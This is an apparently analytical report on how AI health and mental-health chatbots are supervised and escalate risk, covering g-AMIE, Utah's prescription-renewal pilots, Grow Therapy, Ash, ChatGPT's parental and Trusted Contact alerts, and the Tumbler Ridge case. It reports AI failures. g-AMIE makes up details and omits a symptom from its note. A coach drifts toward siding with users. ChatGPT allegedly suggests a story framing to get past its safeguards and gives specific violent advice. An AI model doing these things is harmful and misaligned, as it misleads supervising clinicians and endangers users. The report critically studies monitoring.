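Close supervision is unusual. Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of mental health chatbots built on generative AI, conducted in 11 countries between 2023 and 2025. In a few, people monitored the conversations. Clinicians monitored Limbic Care, which was part of group therapy in Britain's National Health Service, and trained counsellors supervised a chatbot called VCounselor in real time. Moderators reviewed flagged content from two others, Clare and Emohaa. Most of the remaining studies reported no human monitoring during chatbot use.

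Only the Therabot study and a study of the chatbot Woebot reported a formal process for recording adverse events, and no study defined the term. A report of no harm from an unmonitored chatbot is therefore weak evidence of safety. When researchers sent simulated suicidal messages to HopeBot, a chatbot that screens for depression, it gave generic reassurance instead of directing the user to emergency care. In an unmonitored study, researchers might never learn that a real participant had received such a reply.

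The review covers peer-reviewed work found by July 2025, so it may not represent newer or commercial products. Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that services would have the resources to review every conversation by hand. Like Sterz and colleagues, they suggest using software to select the riskier cases.

### Holding back advice until a doctor approves it

Vedadi and colleagues built g-AMIE ("guardrailed" AMIE), a version of AMIE that lets the doctor work at a different time from the patient. One AI agent interviews the patient. A second checks each reply before the patient sees it, and tries up to three times to remove any individual medical advice. Individual medical advice means a diagnosis or a recommendation, such as a treatment, test or referral, tailored to that patient. A third agent then writes a clinical note and a draft message with the proposed diagnosis and next steps.

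The supervising doctor sees the note beside the full transcript and can edit the note. She then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. In Baum and Laux's terms, her approval is a gate for the advice, but the interview takes place without her.

To test this, patient actors played each of 60 scenarios with g-AMIE and with two groups of clinicians. One group was 20 early-career primary care doctors, and the other was ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to take a history without giving advice and write up the case for a supervisor. Another 20 doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the cases without knowing who had conducted the interview. Independent doctors then rated the results.

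| Result | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, as judged by an AI | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Supervisor approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overall quality rated favourably after the supervisor's review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

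The study's conditions were harder for the clinicians than ordinary practice. They had no training in text consultations or in withholding advice, and doctors normally explain what they think as they go. Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates clinicians' abilities. The results better support the conclusion that a doctor can supervise from an AI's notes at least as well as from a colleague's, when the AI and the colleague both consult by text.

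Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less time than doctors needed for a full text consultation in an earlier study. It is unclear how much time this would save compared with an ordinary spoken appointment. Supervisors took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's cases than the human clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer. They said in interviews that the work took considerable effort.

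It is less clear that the supervising doctors' reviews improved the cases. Independent raters judged that their edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 6.7% of scenarios and made them worse in 21.7%. The supervisors did correct details that the AI had made up, and they often added a missing step such as urgent referral. Vedadi and colleagues suspect that the supervisors and raters had different ideas of a good note, which would make the edits look worse than they were.

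Supervisors need the transcript because g-AMIE's note can omit a symptom. In one case, g-AMIE left a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen out of its note, then argued that an inflamed gallbladder was less likely because the patient had no such pain. A doctor who read only the note would have found the reasoning sound.

Approval after the conversation also works poorly in emergencies. An AI that must withhold every tailored referral can't tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, so a real service would need an exception. Supervision depends on the AI asking the right questions, because a supervisor can't find a symptom in the transcript if the AI never asked about it and the patient never mentioned it. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning signs that examiners had listed for each scenario, more than either group of clinicians. The list was deliberately broad, so nobody needed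 to cover all of it.

### Utah's plan to withdraw the doctor in stages

The US state of Utah has gone further, with a pilot designed to stop requiring a doctor's approval once the AI has done well enough. Since December 2025, the health technology company Doctronic has offered prescription renewals through a chatbot. The chatbot confirms that the patient has a valid prescription, asks about side effects and changes in health, and recommends a renewal if it finds no problem. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. The pilot covers about 190 drugs for chronic conditions and excludes pain medicines, ADHD medicines and injections.

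In Utah, doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, after which the AI may renew prescriptions in that class on its own, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) instead describes a review of the first 250 patients. The difference matters because 250 patients spread over 192 drugs would average little more than one check per drug.

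Uncertain cases go to a doctor at any stage. This doctor works for Doctronic's own telehealth service, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of Doctronic's prescription refill pilot. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent review. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a blog post that quotes the state's report, gives a figure of 97%, but this treats a recommendation as correct if at least one of two doctors agreed.

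If the 91% agreement rate is an average across individual reviews and doctors disagreed with the AI at random, both doctors would object to the same renewal less than 1% of the time. They both objected about 3% of the time, which suggests that some of those renewals had a real problem. The excess over chance would be about 22 renewals per 1,000 requests, and these would go straight to the pharmacy if no doctor had to approve them. Slides from the State of Utah describe the risk in the disagreements as generally mild and point out that the doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

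In the other 28% of cases, the AI passed the patient to a doctor without recommending renewal. The reviewers considered 69% of these referrals appropriate and 31% overcautious. Overcaution is the safer error in a new system, but a patient who has run out of tablets may go without them while waiting for an appointment.

The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members wrote to object. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) confirms the date. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wanted the programme suspended immediately. It warned that patients who keep renewing a medicine without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Checking renewals one at a time could easily miss this, because each may look reasonable when nobody asks whether the patient still needs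 the drug.

Doctronic expected in July to move to fully automated renewals soon, but in October a doctor still had to approve every renewal, according to the Hungarian news report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (Origo, 2026). HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported in November that the state had kept the pilot but removed two drugs from the list. Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) runs for 12 months, so its first term may end before the AI has renewed any prescription without a doctor's approval.

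Utah has since approved more pilots of this kind. One, from August AI, also covers prescription renewals. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that prescribers will at first review each renewal before it is issued, and will move to reviewing afterwards only in later phases. Another pilot, from Nolla Health, lets an AI choose among eight acne creams and gels. HealthDay reports that a doctor must approve each prescription in advance for the first 100 patients. The AI then treats another 400 on its own, with a weekly review of its prescriptions. After that, the doctor reviews a monthly sample of at least 10%.

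Reviewing a 10% sample is useful for finding common faults but not for protecting individual patients. Suppose that Nolla's AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and one of them was seriously wrong. The reviewer would have a one in ten chance of reading it, so about ten patients would receive a seriously wrong prescription for each one the reviewer found. That may be acceptable for acne creams, whose side effects are mostly redness, dryness or peeling. It would be much harder to defend for drugs that can interact dangerously with a patient's other medicines.

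### What a record without stops can prove

It is tempting to conclude from AMIE's 100 conversations that a supervisor is unnecessary. But if a dangerous conversation has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is approximately p = 3/n. With no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. The Boston practice had 1,452 urgent visits during the study, and at that rate about 44 of them would have involved a conversation that needed stopping.

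| Supervised cases without a serious event | Highest rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 100, as in the AMIE study | 3% |
| 250, Doctronic's review threshold | 1.2% |
| 500, Nolla's first two stages | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

These limits are too low if the supervisor misses some of the conversations she should stop. If she recognises only half of them, the limit after 100 conversations doubles to 6%. Changing the model during a study also leaves less evidence about each version. Halfway through the AMIE study, the researchers switched to a smaller, faster model because replies were slow. Each model was therefore used in only about 50 conversations, so the limit for each is also about 6%.

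The calculation also applies only to patients like those in the study. Clinic staff had already directed emergencies elsewhere, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and people seeking help with their mental health. Participants needed a computer, had English as their main language, and came with a single complaint. They tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent patients. AMIE never had to send anyone to an emergency department, so the study can't show whether it would do so in time. A public product would be used by the kinds of people the study left out, and screening would not reliably exclude them, since two of the 114 people who started a chat were found to have an excluded problem.

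Knowing that a doctor was watching may also have discouraged patients from arguing with the AI or testing its limits. They also had an appointment within days, when their own doctor could correct a mistake. A service without the supervisor and the appointment would differ from the one the researchers tested.

A fair test is whether the AI causes more harm than the care people would otherwise receive. Requiring proof of near-perfect safety would be unreasonable, because doctors also make mistakes and some patients can't get an appointment at all. Comparing rates of rare harms takes a very large trial. Researchers would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a serious harm rate of two in 1,000 from one in 1,000.

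Few companies will run such a trial before release, but companies can learn more from the supervised cases they already have. It is most useful to record what the AI would have done in each case without the clinician, as Utah's reviews do, rather than only how often clinicians stopped it. Planting dangerous test cases would show whether the AI and its supervisors recognise emergencies too rare to appear in a small study. A company could then remove clinician review first where mistakes are mild and reversible, and restore it after a serious error or a change of model.

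## How deployed products escalate, from their own records

Outside clinical trials, most public information about escalation comes from the companies that run these products. They describe their procedures in some detail but publish much less about results. None of the accounts below shows how long users in danger waited for a person or how many of them got help.

### A coach whose alerts go to the therapist

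Grow Therapy reports that its AI coach held 352,649 conversations in about ten months, and that more than half of the roughly 25,000 clinicians in its network had at least one client using it. The company sets limits before launch, monitors every conversation as it happens, and has clinicians review some of them afterwards. Scult and colleagues argue against the alternative of having a clinician check every reply.

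Clinical psychologists wrote the coach's instructions, which allow it to help a client practise skills from therapy but not to diagnose, recommend medicines, change a treatment plan, guide someone through a trauma or manage a crisis. The coach refers those matters to the therapist. Before releasing a new version, the company tests it on simulated clients whose problems emerge gradually. One asks for help with anxiety and later reveals that she is taking more of her medicine than her doctor prescribed. Other tests check that the system doesn't intervene in harmless conversations. If a version passes, the company gives it to some clients, keeps others on the old one, and compares the two.

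The separate safety model, which checks every message while the coach replies, also looks for signs of psychosis and partner violence. If the concern is mild, the system first asks a question, such as whether a client who describes fights with her husband feels safe at home. If a client reports active suicidal thoughts, the system pauses the conversation, shows her crisis resources, and notifies her therapist through the company's online portal.

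The pause stops the AI from making things worse, but it also ends the conversation when the client may most need one. After an alert on Friday night, she could have only a phone number until the therapist opens the portal, which might be on Monday. Scult and colleagues give no deadline for therapists to respond and don't say who covers for a therapist on holiday. They accept that a client could carry on with another chatbot. In their experience, clients see the benefit of a supervised tool, but they give no figures.

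Another model scores every conversation for qualities such as safety and empathy. Psychologists and clinical social workers then read a selection. They prioritize safety alerts and read a larger share of the low-scoring and unusually long conversations. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations.

According to the company, reviewers confirmed poor quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones, so the scores are useful for deciding what to read first. The fourfold figure doesn't show what share of poor conversations escape review, because that also depends on how many conversations the software flags. If it flags 100 of every 1,000 conversations and 20 of those are poor, a quarter of that rate would make 45 of the 900 unflagged conversations poor. More than two thirds of the poor conversations would then be among those that clinicians mostly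 skip. The figure also measures quality in general, not how well the safety monitor recognises a crisis.

The reviews led to corrections. The company reports that after it changed the threshold for panic symptoms, unnecessary interruptions fell and detection of real danger did not get worse, but it gives no numbers for either claim. The claim about detection especially needs them, because panic attacks and heart attacks can both cause chest pain and breathlessness. A monitor that reacts less to panic symptoms could therefore miss a heart attack.

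Reviewers also noticed the coach taking clients' side in quarrels with other people. The model was picking up the client's view over many messages, so the company reduced how much of the earlier conversation the model could see. This is evidence from real use that a chatbot can drift towards agreement in a long conversation. However, the change may cause the coach to miss something important that the client said earlier.

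Clinicians were less likely to find fault with a low-scoring conversation if the safety monitor had intervened. Scult and colleagues take this to mean that the monitor had often already corrected the conversation. Reviewers may also judge a conversation more leniently when they see that the monitor intervened.

Three of the paper's five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises it, and the fifth is doing research with it. These ties make the missing results more important, though they are no reason to doubt the description of the procedures. The paper doesn't report the number of alerts, how many crises the monitor missed or how long therapists took to respond. The random sample is likely to reveal missed crises only if it is large. If one in 10,000 unflagged conversations involved a crisis, the company would have missed about 35, and a sample of 3,000 would have a 74% chance of containing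 none of them.

### One company's search for missed cases

Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, has looked directly for missed cases. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share them. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, so these too are the company's own figures.

When a user may be in danger, the model that talks to the user in Ash can give crisis resources in its reply, and a separate classifier that reads the user's messages can show them in a banner. To find what the classifier had missed, the researchers had an AI judge read each conversation four times. Two psychologists then read the conversations that the judge had flagged but the classifier had not.

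| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Readings in which the judge had to see possible risk | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations the judge picked out | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Read by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Risk present but missed by the classifier | 45 | 35 |
| No crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

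The classifier missed 80 conversations in which the psychologists found a risk of suicide or self-harm. In 77 of them, the model talking to the user gave crisis resources. One user had a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm, and later used only the code. The classifier missed this, but the other model interpreted the code correctly. Using two detectors helps when they fail on different cases, as these did.

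The three remaining cases involved self-harm without any sign of suicidal intent. In one, the only clue was the abbreviation "SH" in the user's last message. In another, Ash persuaded the user to promise to contact someone but gave no number.

Stamatis and colleagues put the failure rate at 0.38%, or three of the 800 conversations the judge picked out, and call it a lower bound. The psychologists read none of the other 19,200 conversations, so any danger that both the judge and the classifier missed is not counted. December's perfect result may also be partly due to the stricter rule for picking conversations. The classifier did less well on its own, finding only 85% of the dangerous conversations in this group even if all 456 it caught were truly dangerous.

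The audit did not count false alarms. It classified a case as handled once crisis resources appeared, so it can't show whether any of these users contacted a crisis service.

### ChatGPT's alerts to parents

ChatGPT has no therapist to notify, so OpenAI sends alerts to people the user knows. The first alerts, launched in September 2025, go to parents. A parent and a teenager must first link their accounts. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that one sends an invitation and the other accepts it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*, if reviewers find acute distress in a flagged conversation, the company contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out.

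This arrangement depends on the teenager's cooperation. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) reports that teenagers can unlink their accounts at any time, which ends the parent's oversight. Teenagers with the most to hide from their parents may be the most likely to unlink.

Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* that since July 2026, parents with linked accounts may also learn that their child has broken OpenAI's rules on violence. The Youth AI Safety Institute independently tested the self-harm alerts and warned in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) that the product could give parents false confidence.

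In October 2026, OpenAI published its first figures on teenage use, summarised in a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026). OpenAI reports that teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and that fewer than 2% talk to it for more than three hours at a stretch. In nearly half of the conversations in which a reminder to take a break appeared, the user paused or stopped within five minutes. This figure is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because some of those conversations would have ended by then anyway. The figures do not show how many parents received an alert or how long it took to arrive.

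### Trusted Contact for adults

Since May 2026, an adult has been able to nominate one other adult to receive a similar alert. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the process. The user chooses a contact in the settings, and that person must accept within a week for the feature to become active. If the software later detects a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then look at the case, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message.

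OpenAI's message to a trusted contact explains the company's concern in general terms and asks the contact to check in, but includes no transcript. A sample message on the help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* tells recipients they are not responsible for keeping the person safe. The page also warns users that the feature is not an emergency service.

Warning the user first respects her choice and gives her a chance to phone her friend before the alert arrives. OpenAI treats this as a firm rule, so unless the user has seen a warning, no reviewer reads the conversation for this purpose and the contact gets no alert. But people who dread involving anyone else may learn to write more guardedly. OpenAI could check this by comparing what users write before and after a warning.

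Leaving the transcript out of the alert protects the user's privacy but makes it harder for the recipient to judge the urgency. Suppose a woman reads that her brother recently discussed suicide with ChatGPT. She may know things the reviewer doesn't, such as that he lost his job last week. But she can't tell from the alert whether he mentioned a passing thought or a plan for tonight, so she doesn't know how fast to act. OpenAI could ask users in advance whether the alert may include the time of the conversation and how urgent the reviewer thought it was.

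OpenAI's published procedure ends when the alert is sent. OpenAI advises contacts to listen calmly and help the person find more support, but it doesn't describe a way for the contact to confirm seeing the alert, or anyone else to try if the contact hasn't seen it. Each account can have only one contact, so the alert may achieve nothing if that contact is asleep.

The feature can help only people who know about it. NPR (2026) looked for it in September and had trouble finding it. ChatGPT had never mentioned it to the reporter, an editor or several other users, and a colleague who opened a new account saw nothing about it either. When the journalists asked the chatbot about the feature, it first suggested that they might be thinking of another app. This was an informal check by a handful of people, but OpenAI did not dispute the finding. A spokesperson said the feature had seen "good adoption"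 but gave no number, and said it did not yet work in voice conversations.

The spokesperson added that ChatGPT may suggest the feature to a user who shows signs of distress while typing. That could be too late, because the contact then has up to a week to accept. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins said ChatGPT should ideally offer it to all users before any emergency. People with experience of suicidal thoughts also said they wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly, in focus groups run by Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who heads a suicide prevention charity.

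Other users may never choose anyone. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide tend to believe they are a burden on others. She doubts that a chatbot can help them overcome this belief, and wants to see research before she believes the feature saves lives.

Low adoption would limit the benefit however well the later steps worked. Suppose that one in 20 users at risk had an active contact, the software caught 90% of their crises, reviewers confirmed 90% of those, and 70% of contacts read the message in time. An alert would then work for fewer than 3% of the users at risk. With these invented figures, a perfect detector would raise that share by only about a tenth, while raising adoption to half of those at risk would multiply it by ten.

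### Products that alert nobody

Inflection AI published its *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025) for the chatbot Pi to comply with California's law on companion chatbots. According to the protocol, when the software detects talk of suicide or self-harm, Pi acknowledges the user's distress, encourages them to seek support and directs them to local crisis services. Pi also interrupts conversations that could encourage suicide and may pause the chat so the user takes a break. The company says it runs its own safety tests and looks for recurring faults in users' feedback.

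The protocol does not mention anyone who reviews individual cases, so Pi appears to refer users to crisis services without escalating their cases to a person. This makes pausing the chat riskier than it is in Grow Therapy's coach, which notifies a therapist. If a Pi user ignores the link to a crisis service and the chat pauses, nobody else may know that they are in trouble. The protocol also gives no figures for how often Pi detects a crisis, how often it is wrong or how many users follow the link, so readers cannot tell whether the protocol works.

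The companies' descriptions differ most in whether anyone besides the user learns of the danger.

| Product | Human review of a live case | Person notified |
|---|---|---|
| Grow Therapy's coach | By the therapist, after the alert | Therapist |
| ChatGPT with a linked parent | By OpenAI's team, before the alert | Parent |
| ChatGPT with a Trusted Contact | By OpenAI's team, before the alert | An adult the user chose |
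| Ash | None described | None described |
| Pi | None described | None described |

Partnership on AI surveyed how the larger AI companies respond, using its own analysis and what company representatives said at its March 2026 workshop, so the survey relies partly on companies' accounts of themselves. According to Partnership on AI's *When a chatbot becomes your therapist*, the workshop took place at OpenAI's office, and participants included Anthropic, Meta, mental health organisations and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts. The survey found that most of the companies use several measures, from crisis-line referrals to "grounding", exercises that direct attention to the present moment.

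The companies disagree about whether a chatbot should continue a conversation with a user in crisis. In early 2026, Google's policy for Gemini was to redirect a user at high risk to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. OpenAI had ChatGPT respond with empathy and suggest grounding exercises while directing the user to professional help. Anthropic used a classifier that displayed a crisis banner in Claude. Meta offered an optional self-harm filter to developers who build on its Llama models. DeepSeek had no public policy on the subject.

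Stopping the conversation removes the risk of a harmful reply, but a crisis number alone is much less than a clinician would offer. Clinicians normally work out a safety plan with the patient, covering warning signs, ways of coping and people to call. A chatbot that keeps talking could help with parts of such a plan, but it would also have more chances to get something wrong. Partnership on AI lists how to evaluate the outcomes that matter as an open problem, and without evidence on those outcomes, there is no strong case that either policy is safer.

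Trusted Contact appeared two months after the workshop and goes further than the measures above by involving a friend or relative. It still does not connect the user directly with a trained crisis worker.

### When a customer-service bot should hand over

Pharmacies' and insurers' bots also transfer people to staff, but usually for reasons unrelated to danger. A typical bot does so when a customer asks for a person, when it has repeatedly failed to understand her, or when she wants something it can't authorize, such as a large refund. Ruth's message about chest pain would meet none of these conditions, because she hasn't asked for a person and the bot has correctly answered her question about the tablets. The pharmacy needs a separate trigger for danger that works even when the customer seems satisfied.

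It also needs a separate queue, because someone with chest pain can't wait 20 minutes for the next free agent or leave a message for the morning, as a customer disputing a bill can. An agent trained to deal with bills also may not know what to do in a medical emergency.

Measuring a bot by the share of chats that end without a member of staff counts customers who give up as successes. A company may still favor this measure because each of these chats saves money. Suppose that 1,000 people use the bot in a day and 800 of them never reach an agent. The company could report that the bot handled 80% of its customers, even if 100 of those 800 had asked for an agent.

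Crisis lines can also be hard to reach. OpenAI tells users who find a helpline busy to keep trying, or to try text or chat instead. This is sensible advice, but it leaves a person in distress responsible for getting through, whereas a service that had accepted their case could call them back.

### What an operator should record

Operators could fill many of the gaps in these accounts from data they already hold.

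| Measure | Gap it would fill |
|---|---|
| Missed cases, estimated from a random sample of unflagged conversations | Grow Therapy takes such a sample but reports no miss rate. Ash's psychologists read only what an AI judge had picked out. |
| False alarms per 1,000 users | The audit of Ash did not count them, and Grow Therapy gives no figures for its correction on panic symptoms. |
| Time from the user's message to human review | OpenAI states a target for Trusted Contact but not the times it achieves. |
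| Time until the therapist, parent or contact confirms seeing the alert | None of the published procedures sets a deadline for this. |
| Share of users with an active contact or linked parent | OpenAI describes adoption of Trusted Contact as good without giving a number. |
| Share of flagged users who then got help | None of these companies reports it. |
| Requests for a person that ended without one | A customer-service bot's success rate can hide them. |

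Companies should publish their slowest review times as well as the average, and how many alerts missed the target, with nights and weekends shown separately. An average can hide long delays. If reviewers reach 95 of 100 users after 20 minutes and the other five after ten hours, the average is 49 minutes, and the company could truthfully claim an average under an hour.

Whether users got help is the hardest of these to measure. A company could ask the user the next day whether she reached anyone, and ask the contact whether the two of them spoke. People in the worst trouble may be the least likely to answer, so the company should not assume that those who did not reply are safe, and should report how many there were.

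## Cases in which warnings were missed or not passed on

Companies publish little about their failures, but some have become public through lawsuits, a public inquiry and journalists who read the chat logs. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's software and staff detected a user's violent conversations eight months before she killed eight people, but the company did not tell the police. In two suicide cases, ChatGPT recommended crisis services to the user but had no feature for alerting anyone else.

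### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenarios involving gun violence. Mother Jones (2026) reports that employees debated whether to notify the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not notify the police, because company leaders decided the case did not meet its threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. The Wall Street Journal first reported this after the shooting, and OpenAI later confirmed it.

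The user opened a second account and kept talking to ChatGPT. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an education assistant at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia. She then killed herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the killings, the force confirmed in an email quoted in MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

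In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained why the company had not referred the user to the police (O'Leary, 2026). Human reviewers had to decide whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her. From what OpenAI could see at the time, it did not identify "credible and imminent planning". The company has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in the chat. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. Under the new criteria, O'Leary wrote, OpenAI would report the account it banned in June.

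That assurance is hard to evaluate because OpenAI gave it after learning what the user had done. A fairer test would be to mix her conversations with those of other people banned for violent content, hide what happened later, and ask reviewers which accounts they would report. If the reviewers reported hers along with nearly all the others, the new criteria would catch more attackers only by sending the police to many people who were never going to attack anyone.

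OpenAI may also have missed a chance to correct its decision. O'Leary wrote that the company had started refining the criteria with experts "several months ago". The shooting happened only 16 days before the letter, so OpenAI was probably already revising its threshold before the attack. If it had applied the new criteria to recently banned accounts, it might have reported this one in time. O'Leary's commitments do not include reviewing old cases. A company that lowers its threshold should review at least the most serious cases that the old one excluded.

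Requiring a threat to be imminent creates another difficulty, because an attack eight months away is not imminent, however likely it is. Waiting can be reasonable if someone keeps watching for signs that the danger is growing, but the ban closed the account that reviewers had been reading. OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who return did not find the second account until the shooter's name became public. O'Leary promised to improve that system, check the detectors' thresholds periodically, and set up direct contacts with the Canadian police.

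In October 2026, OpenAI announced measures less severe than a ban. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. The company is also working on alerts for parents when it pauses a teenager's account. For an adult, neither ending the chat nor pausing the account involves another person.

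### What the lawsuits add

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026. Shortly before, Altman had said he was "deeply sorry" that the company did not alert the police (Turki, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*, 2026). The mother of a wounded 12-year-old claims that 12 employees had wanted to contact the authorities (CityNews, *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims’ families suing ChatGPT parent company in California*, 2026).

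Thirty more people who were at the school, including students and teachers, sued on 2 September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports their most serious allegation, that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP, but the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. One complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it without first-hand knowledge. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, says it is "absolutely false" that the head of global affairs was involved, and denies that public relations played any part.

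What OpenAI should change depends on which account is correct. If trained investigators recommended a report and an executive with other priorities refused, the company should change who decides. If the investigators applied the threshold as written, it should change the threshold, because different decision-makers would probably have reached the same result.

On 21 September, British Columbia and the local school board filed their own suit. They want OpenAI to pay for policing, health care and a replacement school, among other costs, and to make ChatGPT safer. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) counts it as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case in the same California court. Sharma, who writes about security and AI governance, researched the analysis with a model made by an OpenAI competitor. OpenAI had not yet answered the substance of any of these cases, and it says they should be argued in British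 Columbia.

| Stage | What OpenAI has confirmed | What plaintiffs allege |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software flagged the account in June 2025 | The flag was for "gun violence activity and planning" |
| Human review | Staff considered a report to the police | Investigators found a credible threat and recommended a report |
| Decision | The company judged the case to be below its threshold and banned the account | Executives concerned with public relations overruled the investigators, which OpenAI denies |
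| After the ban | The user opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the shooting | OpenAI supplied ChatGPT again to someone it knew to be dangerous |
| Consequence | Altman apologised for not alerting the police | One telephone call could have prevented the shooting |

The chat logs could settle some of this, but OpenAI refused the province's request to see them, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. Days after the province sued, Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice*, described a Mother Jones investigation of the conversations, which found that the shooter had discussed mass murder with ChatGPT for months and that the chatbot had given her specific advice.

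If so, ChatGPT's own safeguards failed as well as the escalation. But a court judging the June 2025 decision has to separate what the first account contained then from what she wrote later on the second. The later messages can't show that the reviewers overlooked anything, though they may show that OpenAI missed a second opportunity, because its detector should have flagged new conversations about violence even if nobody had linked them to the banned user.

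### What 200 referrals can show

OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Brian Fishman, its head of strategic risks policy, gave evidence about them to the Southport Inquiry, which the British government set up after a man murdered three girls at a dance class in 2024. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that the referrals concerned credible and imminent plans for attacks. Fishman also said experts in the legal team make the judgement calls and the process has improved since the Tumbler Ridge shooting. HeadTopics is a news aggregator and gives the wrong month for that shooting, so its details need some caution.

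Two hundred referrals a quarter is about 15 a week. Over the quarter, it is one referral for every 4.5 million of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users. OpenAI is evidently very selective, but the figure came without a breakdown, so outsiders can't tell whether it is reporting the right people. The 200 might include 180 people who were planning an attack, or only 20. The figure also doesn't show how many dangerous users OpenAI considered and decided not to report. Without comparable figures for earlier quarters, outsiders can't tell whether the new criteria led to more reports.

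OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of 2026. These are separate from referrals, in which OpenAI initiates contact with the authorities.

OpenAI has promised a first Community Safety Report in early 2027. To be useful, it should include the number of cases that reached human review, the number that reviewers recommended for referral, and the number referred. A large gap between the last two would show that someone often overrules the reviewers, which is what the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege. The report should also include how long each referral took and what the police found, where they are willing to tell the company.

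### Two suicides and a hundred referrals

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in the spring of 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. In its answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The company added that he had said to ChatGPT in his last days and weeks that he had repeatedly reached out to people.

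ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* reports that the parents of a teenager who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its safeguards. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* reports that they also allege he got around the safeguards by pretending to write a story, and that ChatGPT suggested this. Their law firm, Edelson, alleges in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged his messages repeatedly and that no meaningful intervention followed.

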